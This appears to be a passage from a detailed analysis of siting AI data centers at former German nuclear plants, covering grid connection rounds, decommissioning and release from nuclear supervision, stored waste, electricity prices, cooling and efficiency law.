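Clean Energy Wire has published two figures for the total capacity that applicants requested. *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026) gave 147 GW in October, and a report on 1 December gave 156 GW. Both count 346 applications, so late entries do not explain the difference. The operators may have corrected some of the capacities while checking the documents. The difference hardly affects the result, since applicants received about 16 percent of the requested capacity on the lower figure and 15 percent on the higher.

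Data centers received almost a quarter of the capacity in this round, compared with about 6 percent of everything the operators had granted under the old method. The 12 winners average 467 MW each, so the operators can connect consumers of the size an AI factory might need, at least in some places.

Together with the earlier commitments, data centers now have 10.1 GW of connections promised or on offer on the transmission grid alone. The government's target for all German data centers in 2030 is about 6 GW. Developers will not build all of these projects, and many will come after 2030, but the total weakens the argument that Germany needs the old nuclear sites to reach its target. The nuclear sites would have to be better than the places that already have an offer.

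Even after a company receives an offer, connection can take years. Dobler (2026) reports in *Orrön Energy erhält Netzanschlussangebote für 4 Gigawatt Rechenzentren und Batteriespeicher in Deutschland* that Orrön, an energy company, received offers for 4 GW of data centers and batteries in Germany, with connection from 2030. This is one company's case, and dates elsewhere may differ. Longer waits are common. Clean Energy Wire cites up to seven years from the International Energy Agency and 10 to 15 years from RheinEnergie, a Cologne energy supplier. RheinEnergie's figure matches waits in the Rhineland's distribution grid, so it is probably too pessimistic for a site beside a transmission substation.

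A project from the review with Nvidia was almost certainly not among the applicants, because the deadline was 30 June, nearly four months before PreussenElektra announced the review. Another developer could have applied for a former nuclear site, but the published results group the winners by use and do not name locations. In September, a Clean Energy Wire headline reported plans for a large battery and a data center at a former German nuclear plant.

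PreussenElektra would have to wait for a later round. The operators planned ten months for the first cycle, which began in April 2026, and have not set dates for the second. If the second cycle started right after the first and took as long to produce results, new offers would arrive in autumn 2027 at the earliest. Before applying, the company could check the operators' maps of available capacity. If a map shows no free bay or capacity at a substation, applicants can generally expect no offer there in that cycle, although more of either may become available later.

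The rules may also change before then. The German government's bill would require the operators to submit a common procedure to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator, by 1 January 2027. The operators could give priority to certain kinds of applicants and keep capacity free for them. Permitted reasons include that several customers would use one connection point efficiently, or that a local or regional plan designates the area. Both could favor a former power plant if the municipality supports the project and the data center shares its bay with another user.

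### Ways to connect sooner

Two days after PreussenElektra's announcement, news broke that the economy ministry planned a law to secure grid connections for data centers and industry. Batteries still dominated applications under the new procedure. In 50Hertz's area, they made up 141 of 179, Clean Energy Wire reported, citing the news service Tagesspiegel Background. The grid operators had already asked for quotas on batteries and electrolysers in February, and on 1 December they said quotas were "urgently" needed.

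Such a law could improve PreussenElektra's chances against a battery developer who wants the same bay, and so shorten the wait for an AI factory. It would not give the company an advantage in speed over other data centers, since projects on greenfield sites would benefit from the same quota.

Another way is a flexible connection agreement, which lets the grid operator limit the customer's power at certain times. In the invented example, the two circuits can carry 2,000 MW together, which leaves room for a 1,300 MW data center. The limit is 300 MW only because a circuit might fail. A data center that could reliably cut its demand when that happened could be larger than 300 MW, or could connect before the operator had built a third circuit.

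So far these agreements have been voluntary, and few customers have signed one. Under the German government's bill, a transmission system operator could require such an agreement before connecting a customer if it can show that capacity is short and the regulator has approved the limit. The customer could avoid this requirement by paying to remove the bottleneck. An AI data center at a former nuclear site might have to choose between accepting interruptions and paying for new lines.

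Nvidia and the US software company Emerald AI are developing the technology for such interruptions. Emerald AI's software, Conductor, can slow or postpone less urgent computing while protecting priority work. According to Nvidia, its contribution includes DSX Flex, a software library that links AI factories to grid services. The two companies have tried the approach at five commercial data centers and planned a first commercial-scale deployment in Virginia for late 2026.

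In one of these trials, in Phoenix in 2025, Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by a quarter for three hours. If a whole data center could do the same, the one in the example could normally draw 400 MW and drop to the permitted 300 MW when needed. That would be useful, but 400 MW is still far below the 1,300 MW that the circuits can carry on a normal day. To draw more, the operator would need a large battery, generators, or customers who accept long interruptions.

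A few trials would also not be enough to convince a grid operator that the data center would cut its demand within minutes whenever a circuit was lost, and keep it down until the repair was complete. A battery can cover the first hours, but a damaged line may be out of service for days. The data center could pause model training if the progress had been saved, but users would notice immediately if it slowed down a service they were using. The owner's expensive chips would also sit idle.

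Nvidia, which sells AI hardware, estimates that flexible AI data centers could help make up to 100 GW of capacity available in the US power system. The estimate is based on power systems having spare capacity for most of the year. That is also true in Germany, but it is little evidence of whether the lines around a particular PreussenElektra plant could supply a data center. Nvidia's experience with flexible data centers could still make it a more useful partner in negotiations with TenneT.

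The third option is to share a connection. Under the maturity procedure, an applicant can combine a data center and a battery in one application if each has at least 100 MW, and the combination earns extra points, according to Vier ÜNB. The operators make one offer for both. The battery could charge when the lines have spare capacity and help supply the data center when they don't. A former nuclear plant with a gigawatt-size bay suits this arrangement well, and sharing may be the most realistic way to benefit from the old connection.

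### The connection charge

A large new customer also pays the grid operator a one-off charge, the Baukostenzuschuss, toward the cost of expanding the grid, in addition to paying for its own line and substation. Operators usually calculate the charge by multiplying the agreed withdrawal capacity by the grid's average annual capacity price over the past five years. At an assumed 100 euros per kilowatt, a 300 MW data center would pay 30 million euros. That is small compared with the several billion euros that such a data center costs, including its chips.

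A former power plant is unlikely to get much of a discount on the connection charge. The charge depends on withdrawal capacity, which is how much power a site can draw from the grid, so the 1,360 MW that Grohnde could once feed in would not reduce it. At most, the owner could argue that the site already has the smaller withdrawal capacity that the plant needed for its own operations.

Location could make a larger difference. Since late 2024 the Federal Network Agency has allowed the transmission system operators to charge less where new demand relieves the grid. Brokdorf, Stade and Unterweser are in the windy north, where the lines to the south are often full and operators have to switch off wind turbines. A data center there could use some of this power before it reaches the bottleneck. A data center at Isar or Grafenrheinfeld would add to demand south of the bottleneck, at least until SuedLink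 and SuedOstLink are running.

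## Whether the land is free: dismantling, nuclear law and stored waste

A grid connection is useful only if a developer can build next to it. At PreussenElektra's six newer plants, the land under the reactors will probably not be free before the late 2030s. Other parts of a site can become available much sooner, because German authorities can release land from nuclear supervision piece by piece. In the next few years, developers could therefore build a data center only on land not needed for dismantling.

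Since 2017, the Atomic Energy Act has required owners to dismantle closed commercial nuclear plants without delay, so they can no longer seal a reactor for decades while its radioactivity declines. The goal in Germany is always to release the whole site, with no restrictions remaining from its nuclear past. The owner can return it to open land, which the industry calls a "green meadow", or keep it for industrial use, a "brown meadow".

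### The order of the work

Decommissioning usually takes about 20 years from the first permit, according to the GRS brochure *Stilllegung kerntechnischer Anlagen* (Braunroth, Dewald and colleagues, 2026). The plant histories in the annual status report from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, show how long individual stages have taken (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2026, *Statusbericht Kernenergie in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2025*).

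1. Workers move the fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. After about five years it is cool enough to go into steel casks for interim storage. Brokdorf was free of fuel in February 2026, four years after it closed, while Isar 1 took nine and a half years.
2. The state government grants a dismantling permit after an environmental assessment and a public consultation. PreussenElektra waited between four and seven years for the first permit at each of its six newer plants. It applied for Brokdorf's in 2017, so more than half of the wait passed while the reactor was still running.
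3. Workers flush the cooling circuit with chemicals to remove radioactive deposits, then cut up the reactor vessel and the concrete shield around it. They do this by remote control and partly under water, which blocks radiation and holds back dust. The work usually needs a second permit. At Unterweser, the vessel and shield were gone within four and a half years of that permit.
4. Workers clear out the remaining equipment, clean the walls and floors and measure them for radioactivity. At Würgassen, ten years passed between the end of nuclear dismantling in 2014 and the official release of the reactor's buildings in December 2024.
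5. The authority confirms the measurements and releases the buildings and land from nuclear supervision.
6. The owner demolishes the buildings under ordinary building law. A plant with a pressurized water reactor, the type at six of the eight plants, weighs about 600,000 tonnes, nearly all of it concrete. PreussenElektra has not yet completed this stage anywhere.

The stages overlap. At Isar 2, dismantling began while fuel was still in the pool. Work under the second permit often runs in parallel with work under the first.

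Measurement is the hardest stage to schedule, because it can reveal problems that nobody planned for. At Stade, in January 2014, workers found contamination at the bottom of the reactor's steel containment. They had to remove the concrete there instead of cleaning it and measuring it in place. At the end of 2025, PreussenElektra was still waiting for permission to demolish the reactor building. A delay like this would be a serious problem for a developer who had promised customers a data center on that plot.

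PreussenElektra is dismantling its reactor vessels as a series, which should speed up work at the later plants, but a delay at one could hold up the next. It hired the GNS group to cut up and package all six remaining vessels, each weighing 400 to 500 tons, in one project that should take ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GNS Group receives another major dismantling order from PreussenElektra*. By the end of 2025, the vessels at Unterweser and Isar 1 had been removed and work on Grafenrheinfeld's had begun.

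### Where the eight plants stand

The table shows the status at the end of 2025, plus later permits and fuel removal. The "20-year estimate" column adds the 20 years given by Braunroth and colleagues to the year of the first permit. These dates are not PreussenElektra's own plans.

| Plant | Gross power | Shutdown | Dismantling permits | Present stage | 20-year estimate | Interim storage on the site |
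|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Würgassen | 670 MW | 1994 | First in 1997, three more since | Reactor removed, buildings released but still standing | 2017 | Low- and intermediate-level waste |
| Stade | 672 MW | 2003 | First in 2005, last in 2011 | Reactor removed, release for demolition pending | 2025 | Low- and intermediate-level waste |
| Unterweser | 1,410 MW | 2011 | 2018 and 2021 | Vessel and shield removed | 2038 | Spent fuel and other waste |
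| Isar 1 | 912 MW | 2011 | 2017 and 2023 | Vessel removed | 2037 | Spent fuel and other waste, shared with Isar 2 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | 1,345 MW | 2015 | 2018 and 2022 | Cutting up the vessel | 2038 | Spent fuel and other waste |
| Grohnde | 1,430 MW | 2021 | 2023 and 2026 | Early dismantling | 2043 | Spent fuel; second hall under construction |
| Brokdorf | 1,480 MW | 2021 | 2024; second applied for in 2024 | Free of fuel, early dismantling | 2044 | Spent fuel; second hall planned |
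| Isar 2 | 1,485 MW | 2023 | 2024 and 2026 | Early dismantling | 2044 | Spent fuel and other waste, shared with Isar 1 |

The 20-year rule was too optimistic for the two oldest plants. At the end of 2025, Würgassen was eight years past its date, and Stade had reached its date without being finished. Dismantling the newer plants may go faster, since PreussenElektra now has more experience and its contractors have better tools. Unterweser's vessel and shield had been removed less than eight years after the first permit.

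Government figures on decommissioning costs suggest a similar period. According to Braunroth and colleagues, the owners of Germany's nuclear plants expect to draw on their provisions for the work until 2047, though annual spending should stay below one billion euros from 2034. Most of the expensive work should therefore be over by the mid-2030s, but cleaning, measuring and demolition would continue for years. This matters to a developer because even a nearly empty reactor building still occupies the land.

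Grohnde and Isar 2 now have all the dismantling permits they need. Grohnde received its last one in May, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *Permit granted for the second phase of Grohnde decommissioning work* (2026). The pace at both sites depends mainly on the dismantling work and the later measurements.

Isar 1 may stay in use for longer than its early closure suggests. In May 2025 PreussenElektra received permission to handle more radioactive material from Isar 2 at the plant, as well as material from Grafenrheinfeld. The company avoids building the same equipment several times, but part of Isar 1 will be needed until work at the younger plants is well advanced.

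### Release from nuclear supervision

Sections 31 to 42 of the Radiation Protection Ordinance set out the rules for release. The basic criterion is that released material, buildings or land may expose a member of the public to a dose in the range of 10 microsieverts a year. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, the unit for the biological effect of radiation. People in Germany receive about 2,100 microsieverts a year from natural sources, so the permitted extra dose equals less than two days of natural exposure.

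Because inspectors cannot measure a future dose directly, the ordinance sets a maximum level of radioactivity for each radioactive substance and kind of release. If the measured level is lower, the material meets the dose criterion. Workers measure open ground with mobile detectors and other instruments. If the soil exceeds the limit, the owner has to dig it out and dispose of it as radioactive waste, though Braunroth and colleagues say this is rarely necessary. The state authority approves the method, and independent experts check the results.

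Release can be unrestricted or limited to a specific purpose, such as sending rubble to a landfill. Once the authority has released land without restrictions, a data center there would not need a nuclear permit, and its staff would not need radiation monitoring. Land that was never exposed to contamination can leave supervision by a simpler route, called Herausgabe, in which the owner uses the site's history and some measurements to show that the land is not contaminated. Land that PreussenElektra owns outside the licensed plant area doesn't need to be released.

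Authorities can release parts of a site while dismantling continues on the rest. The clearest precedent is Mülheim-Kärlich, a 1,302 MW plant on the Rhine that belongs to RWE. Its licensed area has shrunk in steps to six hectares, the land still needed for dismantling. At the end of 2025, workers were still cutting up the reactor vessel. At Biblis, another RWE plant, the first part to leave nuclear supervision was a building that once housed emergency cooling equipment. RWE now leases it out.

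Construction of an AI factory therefore does not have to wait until the last reactor building is demolished, but releasing part of a site from nuclear supervision can still take years. RWE demolished the cooling towers of Biblis A in February 2023, and nearly three years later the cleared land was still under nuclear supervision. RWE plans to use the simpler route to release this land. Mülheim-Kärlich had been closed since 1988, so RWE had far more time there than PreussenElektra has had at Brokdorf or Isar 2.

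### How much land is available

The World Nuclear News report on PreussenElektra's announcement does not give the area of any of the sites in hectares. A 300 MW data center might need roughly 15 to 30 hectares, including its substation, cooling equipment and backup generators, depending on how many floors it has. The six hectares at Mülheim-Kärlich suggest that dismantling a large reactor can require much less land than the plant once occupied.

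What is known about the individual sites is uneven:

- At Würgassen, the authority released the outdoor area in 2017.
- At Stade, PreussenElektra is demolishing buildings outside the former radiation zone, which should open up more ground.
- At Unterweser, a spent fuel hall and two waste halls take up part of the site.
- At Isar, two plants share the land with a spent fuel hall, a waste hall and the equipment for treating material from elsewhere.
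- At Grafenrheinfeld, PreussenElektra blew up both cooling towers in August 2024, ten years earlier than planned, after many residents had asked for it. It intends to store material from the dismantling on the cleared land.
- At Grohnde, construction of a second storage hall began in 2024.
- At Brokdorf, the company has applied to store waste in a new hall, but the plant has no cooling towers whose removal could free a large plot.

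Grafenrheinfeld shows that cleared land is not necessarily available. Dismantling produces large amounts of steel and concrete, which workers sort, measure and store until they can take it away. According to Braunroth and colleagues, the amount of space on a site affects how fast this work can go. A plot that looks empty may therefore be needed to keep the dismantling on schedule.

Giving up such a plot early could be expensive. Of the three main categories of decommissioning costs, owners spend the most on keeping a closed plant safe and staffed, and the least on dismantling it. If a lack of storage space delayed the work by a year, PreussenElektra would pay for another year of guards, ventilation and specialist staff, and the rent from a data center would have to cover that. The company could avoid the delay by moving material to other land nearby, but this would mean more transport and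 perhaps another permit.

### The spent fuel stays

Five of the seven sites have a hall that stores spent fuel: Unterweser, Isar, Grafenrheinfeld, Grohnde and Brokdorf. Würgassen and Stade have none, because their owners sent the fuel to France for reprocessing, which Germany allowed until 2005. Those two sites hold only low- and intermediate-level waste, mostly from operation and dismantling.

BGZ, a federal company, took over PreussenElektra's spent fuel halls on 1 January 2019 and has since taken over many of the halls for other waste. The halls are legally separate from the plants, so a plant can leave nuclear supervision while the hall next to it continues to operate. But the two may still share services such as power supply or site security, so BGZ has to make its halls self-sufficient before the plants around them are gone. At Obrigheim, an EnBW plant, the authorities confirmed in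 August 2023 that the waste hall was self-sufficient, more than three and a half years after BGZ had taken it over.

The licenses for the five spent fuel halls run for 40 years from the arrival of the first cask and expire in 2046 or 2047. The fuel will almost certainly stay longer. Germany wanted to choose a site for a deep repository by 2031, but in 2022 the federal company in charge of the search said the choice could take until between 2046 and 2068. Construction would take many more years. An AI factory that opened at Grohnde in 2032 would probably have spent fuel next to it for its entire working life. Renewable Energy Industry pointed out that the second dismantling permit for Grohnde changed nothing about the hall.

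Low- and intermediate-level waste may leave sooner. It is supposed to go to Konrad, a former iron ore mine in Lower Saxony, where disposal should begin in the early 2030s. But Konrad will take waste from all over Germany, so the waste in any one storage hall could stay there until well after Konrad opens.

A storage hall would limit what a neighbor can build. BGZ needs land for its fence, guards and access routes, including a route for removing casks that weigh more than 100 tonnes. The safety case for a spent fuel hall also has to cover nearby fires and explosions. A large data center usually has dozens of diesel generators with fuel tanks, and often large batteries, so BGZ and the authorities would want to know how far these are from the hall. They would also look at tall cranes during construction.

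Security is harder for outsiders to assess because the authorities keep the details secret. They have tightened it over time. In July 2022, for example, BASE approved additional structural protection for Brokdorf's hall. Future requirements could take up more land or restrict a neighbor's access. Radiation is unlikely to be the deciding issue. The legal limit on exposure from such facilities is 1,000 microsieverts a year for members of the public, which would include data center staff. The casks and walls are meant to keep exposure below that limit.

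None of this rules out a data center, but the developer would have to agree on distances and access with a federal company that has no commercial interest in the project. The plans would also have to leave room to enlarge or strengthen the hall, because the fuel may stay there for several decades after the present license ends.

### Why the servers would need new buildings

The computers are very unlikely to go inside the old reactor building, despite headlines about "converting" nuclear plants. A reactor building is a thick concrete shell around a steel containment, with small rooms, heavy internal walls and few openings. A data center needs large, regular halls with easy access for cables, cooling pipes and equipment that the operator replaces every few years.

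Timing is a bigger obstacle than layout, because nobody could install servers until the authority had released the building, which is one of the last steps. By then workers may have cut away contaminated surfaces or whole walls and added temporary supports to keep the structure standing. Release for demolition also has different limits from release for further use. At Stade, PreussenElektra has applied for release for demolition, so it evidently has no plans to reuse the reactor building.

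The turbine hall is a better candidate. In a pressurized water reactor, the steam that drives the turbine is kept separate from the water that touches the fuel, so the hall normally stays free of radioactive contamination. It is also large and is emptied early. For the same reasons, however, owners want to use it for storing and processing material from the reactor. Würgassen and Isar 1 had boiling water reactors, in which steam from the reactor goes through the turbine, so their turbine halls are part of the radiation zone.

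The existing examples of reuse are modest. At Gundremmingen, RWE turned the technical building of the oldest reactor into a workshop for cleaning and treating radioactive material from the two newer ones. The leased building at Biblis is a small auxiliary structure. PreussenElektra could offer a data center company offices, warehouses or workshops, which might be useful during construction. The halls for the chips would almost certainly be new, so a developer would be getting building land with some infrastructure.

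### Würgassen and Brokdorf

Würgassen's land is the closest to being free. The plant closed in 1994 after inspectors found cracks in a steel structure around the reactor core, and the last fuel left in 1996. Workers had measured the outdoor area by 2016, and the authority released it in December 2017, seven years before it released the buildings of the radiation zone. A developer could in principle build on that outdoor land today without waiting for the reactor building to be demolished.

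Stored waste could delay clearing the plot under the buildings. PreussenElektra has turned a former emergency cooling building into a store for low- and intermediate-level waste, and wants to demolish it together with the neighboring buildings. The waste has to be removed first, which should happen over the next few years. It cannot go to BGZ's hall on the same site because that hall is full. If no other store takes the waste, demolition may have to wait for the Konrad repository.

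PreussenElektra has applied to leave concrete structures more than two meters below the surface in place after demolition. The concrete is harmless if it meets the release limits, but it could get in the way of new foundations, cable ducts and pipes. At Niederaichbach, the first German nuclear plant to become a green meadow, the reactor building's foundations also stayed in the ground because removing them would have meant lowering the groundwater. Other riverside sites could have the same problem.

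Brokdorf was more than twice as powerful as Würgassen and closed 27 years later. PreussenElektra received the dismantling permit in October 2024 and started using it that December. At the end of 2025, workers were still examining the plant for radioactivity and preparing to dismantle it. Removing the last fuel in February 2026 ended the need to cool the fuel pool and made it easier to shut down other systems.

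Older plants give a rough idea of when Brokdorf's reactor plot could be free. At Unterweser, the vessel and shield were gone by the end of 2025, almost eight years after the first permit, but the buildings were not yet clean. At the same speed, Brokdorf would reach that stage around 2032. If cleaning and measurement then took ten years, as they did at Würgassen, the authority would release the buildings in about 2042, and demolition would follow. PreussenElektra might save several years, since Würgassen was the first large plant it dismantled, but hardly enough to offer the plot to a developer in the early 2030s.

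An AI factory at Brokdorf in this decade would therefore have to stand beside the old plant. PreussenElektra would first have to identify land that it does not need for the dismantling or the planned waste hall. If that land is inside the licensed area, the company would have to measure it for contamination or document that it was never contaminated, and then move the fence. The state authority could examine this while the developer designed the data center, so construction before 2030 is possible if PreussenElektra starts soon and enough land is left over. The company has not published a site plan that shows whether there is enough.

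## Electricity, cooling water and waste heat

An AI factory at a former nuclear plant would have to buy all its electricity, as it would anywhere else in Germany. The northern sites are close to wind farms whose output the grid often cannot fully use, but power costs the same there as in Bavaria. Every site has a river, but this matters less than it used to because the newest AI computers can run with almost no cooling water. Waste heat is the hardest problem because German law requires new data centers to reuse some of it, and few people live close enough to these plants to use it.

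### How much electricity it would use

A 1 GW data center running at 90 percent of capacity uses about 7.9 TWh a year (1,000 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). The German government's data center strategy puts the electricity use of all German data centers in 2025 at about 21 TWh, roughly 4 percent of the national total.

| Size | Electricity per year | Compared with all German data centers in 2025 | Share of national consumption |
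|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.8 TWh | 4% | 0.15% |
| 300 MW | 2.4 TWh | 11% | 0.45% |
| 1 GW | 7.9 TWh | 38% | 1.5% |

The two smaller sizes are closer to current German projects. Even the 12 data centers that won connection offers in December average less than half a gigawatt. A 1 GW facility would use about 70 percent of what Isar 2 generated in a typical year.

The 90 percent load is on the high side. German data centers draw about 2,400 MW on average (21 TWh spread over the year), which is 80 percent of their installed 2,980 MW. The computers' actual load is lower still, because the 2,980 MW covers only the computers while the 21 TWh includes cooling. But training AI models keeps chips busier than ordinary office software, so a dedicated AI data center could come close to 90 percent.

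The national total is also uncertain because it rests on voluntary industry surveys. Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, considers these surveys distorted, since few operators would admit to wasting power. In August 2026 the economics ministry published the first official register. It lists 319 data centers by name and another 166 anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000 that have to report.

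Forecasts are much higher for the years in which an AI factory would operate. *NRW als KI-Standort* (Demary and Küper, 2026) cites estimates of 80 to 100 TWh for all German data centers in 2045. By then, heat pumps and electric cars will also need far more electricity.

### Where the power would come from

The law requires German data centers to cover half of their consumption with renewable electricity, and all of it from 1 January 2027. The rule applies to the annual balance, and operators can meet it by buying certificates, called guarantees of origin, for renewable electricity generated at another time and place, including hydropower from Norway. A data center at Brokdorf with enough certificates would still run partly on gas and coal on a windless January evening.

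A stricter approach is a long-term contract with a new wind or solar farm, because this adds generation, while certificates alone mostly change who gets the credit for existing plants. A 300 MW data center would need the yearly output of about 850 MW of onshore wind in northern Germany, or some 140 large turbines. Using solar panels in Bavaria instead would take around 2,400 MW of capacity and roughly 2,400 hectares of land.

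The government's strategy also mentions companies that want to generate their own power from fossil fuels where grid capacity is short. PreussenElektra has not proposed this. Gas turbines could get an AI factory running sooner, but the developer would need a gas supply and more permits, and would lose some of the benefit of choosing a site with a strong grid connection.

### Wind in the north, demand in the south

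Germany has a single wholesale electricity price, which does not reflect bottlenecks in the grid within the country. On a windy day, a factory in Bavaria can buy power from a wind farm in Schleswig-Holstein even if the lines between them are full. The transmission system operators then have to order wind farms in the north to reduce their output, start power stations in the south to replace it, and compensate the owners of both. Grid users pay for this through their fees. In 2024, operators curtailed about 9 TWh of renewable electricity, most of it wind power from the north.

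New demand at Brokdorf, Stade or Unterweser is therefore better for the power system and the climate than new demand at Isar or Grafenrheinfeld, though by less than the 9 TWh figure would imply. Curtailment happens only during certain hours, while a data center runs all the time. If the wind farms around Brokdorf had surplus power for 1,500 hours a year, a 300 MW data center could use at most 0.45 TWh of it, about a fifth of its annual consumption. For the rest of the year, it would add to demand on the grid.

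Another advantage of Brokdorf is its proximity to NordLink, a 1,400 MW cable from Norway that joins the German grid at Wilster in Schleswig-Holstein, about 10 km from the plant. The cable can bring in hydropower when the wind is weak.

SuedLink and SuedOstLink, the two north-south lines under construction, are meant to relieve the bottleneck. They will carry direct current, which loses little power over long distances but needs large converter stations to connect to the ordinary grid. These stations are usually built only at the ends of a line, and they also take up land near some of the old plants. The dates in the table are the operators' plans as of 2025.

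| Line | Capacity | Northern end | Southern end | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuedLink | 4 GW in two cables | Brunsbüttel and Wilster, both within 20 km of Brokdorf | Near Heilbronn, and Bergrheinfeld, a few kilometers from Grafenrheinfeld | End of 2028 |
| SuedOstLink | 2 GW, with a second 2 GW to follow | Near Magdeburg | Beside the Isar plant | End of 2027 |

Both lines were originally due in 2022, so a developer should not rely too heavily on the new dates. Grohnde and Würgassen gain little directly from SuedLink because it has no converter station near them.

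The new transmission lines will narrow the difference in electricity supply between north and south. Wind power that operators now curtail near Brokdorf will flow to Bavaria instead, leaving less surplus for a local data center. The first 2 GW of capacity at Isar will be slightly less than the 2.4 GW that the two reactors there once generated, and a line carrying wind power runs below full capacity much of the time. An AI data center opening at Isar in the early 2030s would have a better supply than one opening today, but it would share the new line with all of southern Bavaria.

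### What the electricity would cost

A northern site does not get cheaper electricity for being near the wind farms. As Demary and Küper explain, supply and demand set a single wholesale price for the whole country, and transmission grid fees have also been uniform since 2023. Grid operators may offer a lower connection charge in the north, but this is a one-off payment.

If Germany split into several price zones, power would be cheaper at Brokdorf and more expensive at Isar. A 2025 study by the European transmission system operators found that five zones would bring the largest economic benefit. The German government opposes a split, so a developer could treat lower prices in the north as a possible bonus and higher prices in the south as a risk.

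A rough estimate for a 300 MW data center connected directly to the transmission grid looks like this:

| Component | Euros per MWh |
|---|---|
| Wholesale electricity, 2025 average | about 90 |
| Transmission grid fee | 2 to 13 |
| Levies | about 15 |
| Electricity tax | about 20 |
| Total | about 127 to 138 |

The grid fee is again based on an assumed annual price of 100 euros per kilowatt, or about 13 euros per MWh when spread over 7,884 hours (90 percent of the year). The lower figure reflects a discount of up to 85 percent, currently available at that level of use to customers with very steady demand. But the ordinance behind the discount expires at the end of 2028, before an AI factory at one of these sites is likely to open. The Federal Network Agency is designing new fees, and the government wants them to take account of data centers that can vary their demand or supply waste heat.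 Data centers are also at a disadvantage on tax, because they pay the full rate while manufacturers are exempt from nearly all of it.

The average wholesale price of electricity in 2025 was about 60 euros per megawatt-hour in France and about 40 in Finland. Prices in northern Sweden were lower still, but Sweden has taxed data centers at the full rate since 2023, which cancels part of the advantage. US industrial customers paid about 75 euros on average, including grid charges, and less in states such as Texas. A 300 MW data center in Germany would pay about 120 to 150 million euros a year more than it would at the US average. Compared with France, the difference in wholesale prices alone would cost it about 70 million euros a year, more than twice the estimated one-off connection charge for such a site.

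Demary and Küper point out that Frankfurt became a major data center location although German electricity was never cheap, and argue that a reliable supply can make up for the price. They contrast Germany with the United States, where the average customer lost power for 126 minutes in 2024. But their measure of German outages covers only low- and medium-voltage customers, so it is weak evidence about the supply to a data center on a 380,000-volt line. Frankfurt also attracted banks and internet companies that wanted to be close to each other. Developers who train AI models have less reason to be near their users, and the German government expects them to build where electricity is cheap.

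Germany's electricity prices make its sites less attractive for training AI models than for serving German customers who want their data to stay in the country. They don't put a former nuclear site at a disadvantage to a German greenfield site, where the price would be the same.

### How much cooling a data center needs

A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and has to get rid of the rest. Grohnde's reactor produced about 3,900 MW of heat for 1,430 MW of electricity, so the cooling system had to remove nearly 2,500 MW. A data center turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, so a 300 MW facility would have to remove about 300 MW, an eighth of Grohnde's load. A 1 GW data center would need two-fifths of Grohnde's cooling capacity.

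It could get rid of this heat in three ways:

- **River water in one pass.** Pumps bring in water, a heat exchanger warms it, and it flows back. Removing 300 MW while warming the water by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 7 cubic meters a second.
- **Evaporation.** In a wet cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. At 90 percent load, a 300 MW data center would evaporate about 3.5 million cubic meters a year, as much as more than 75,000 people use at home.
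- **Dry cooling.** Fans blow outside air over closed pipes, much as in a car radiator. This uses almost no water, but it needs more space and some extra electricity.

The old cooling equipment would not suit a data center very well. Engineers sized the intakes and pumps for a plant that gave off about eight times as much heat as a 300 MW data center, so a developer would probably keep the intake structure at most and install smaller pumps. The tall cooling towers rely on rising warm air to draw in fresh air from below, and a much smaller heat load would weaken that draft. Grafenrheinfeld's towers are already gone, and Brokdorf never had any.

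Reusing the intake could still avoid some construction in the riverbank, which is expensive and needs its own environmental assessment. This is possible only if PreussenElektra keeps the intake during dismantling.

### Whether the water permits survive

The old water permits would probably not cover a data center. Under the Federal Water Act, a permit allows the holder to use a river for a specific purpose, in a specific way and up to a specific amount. It can pass to a new owner with the facility, but cooling computers is a different purpose from cooling a reactor, so the developer would need to apply for a new permit. The application should be easier than for an untouched stretch of river, because the authorities have decades of measurements and the data center would add much less heat than the reactor did.

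The permit would also limit how much the data center could warm the river. Authorities commonly set a maximum water temperature, often 28°C, to protect fish. This would restrict river cooling during heat waves, when the data center needed cooling most. A power plant can reduce its output for a few days, but most data centers have customers who expect uninterrupted service. The developer would therefore have to build a backup cooling system. Once it had dry coolers that could handle the hottest day, using river water would save only some of the electricity needed for fans.

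Nvidia's current systems make dry cooling much easier. Older data centers blow chilled air past the servers. In the Vera Rubin systems, liquid flows over the chips and can enter at up to 45°C. Dry coolers can usually bring liquid to within 5 to 10°C of the outside temperature, so they can supply 45°C liquid without refrigeration machines on all but the very hottest German days. Storage and network equipment may still need cooler air, but it produces only a small part of the heat.

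For an AI factory with such systems, river access would be useful but not decisive. The Cushman & Wakefield site index that Demary and Küper describe partly reflects this, since it counts the availability of electricity and land among the most important factors and gives water a low weight. DoNews's "mature cooling systems" are therefore worth much less than they would need to be to support the headline claim of cheap construction.

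### The Energy Efficiency Act

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets limits for new data centers that go beyond EU law. Its main measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The lowest possible PUE is 1. According to Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry association, data centers that start operating from July 2026 may not exceed 1.2 and must use their waste heat.

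German data centers have an average power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total energy use to the energy used by the computers, of 1.43. Of 300 MW drawn from the grid, about 210 MW would reach the computers at that average, compared with 250 MW at a PUE of 1.2. A third of the data centers that reported individually to the new register already meet the future requirements, Burtscher notes, citing the Federal Environment Agency. Another third are above 1.5. An AI factory with warm-liquid cooling should easily meet the PUE limit, at least when it is well used. If customers rent space and leave it half empty, the cooling and power equipment still consumes energy and the PUE rises.

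The waste heat rule is harder to satisfy. The required share of reused energy rises in steps and reaches 20 percent for data centers that open from July 2028, which would include almost any AI factory at a PreussenElektra site. Existing German data centers reuse just under 3 percent of their energy. The act already exempts data centers in some cases, such as when the operator of a nearby heat network turns down an offer of heat at cost.

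The federal government wants to loosen these rules. Its draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would generally reduce the act to the minimum that EU law requires. The draft defines a data center as a facility with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, so the act would still cover an AI factory. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reports that operators would get more time to meet the efficiency limits and to switch to renewable electricity.

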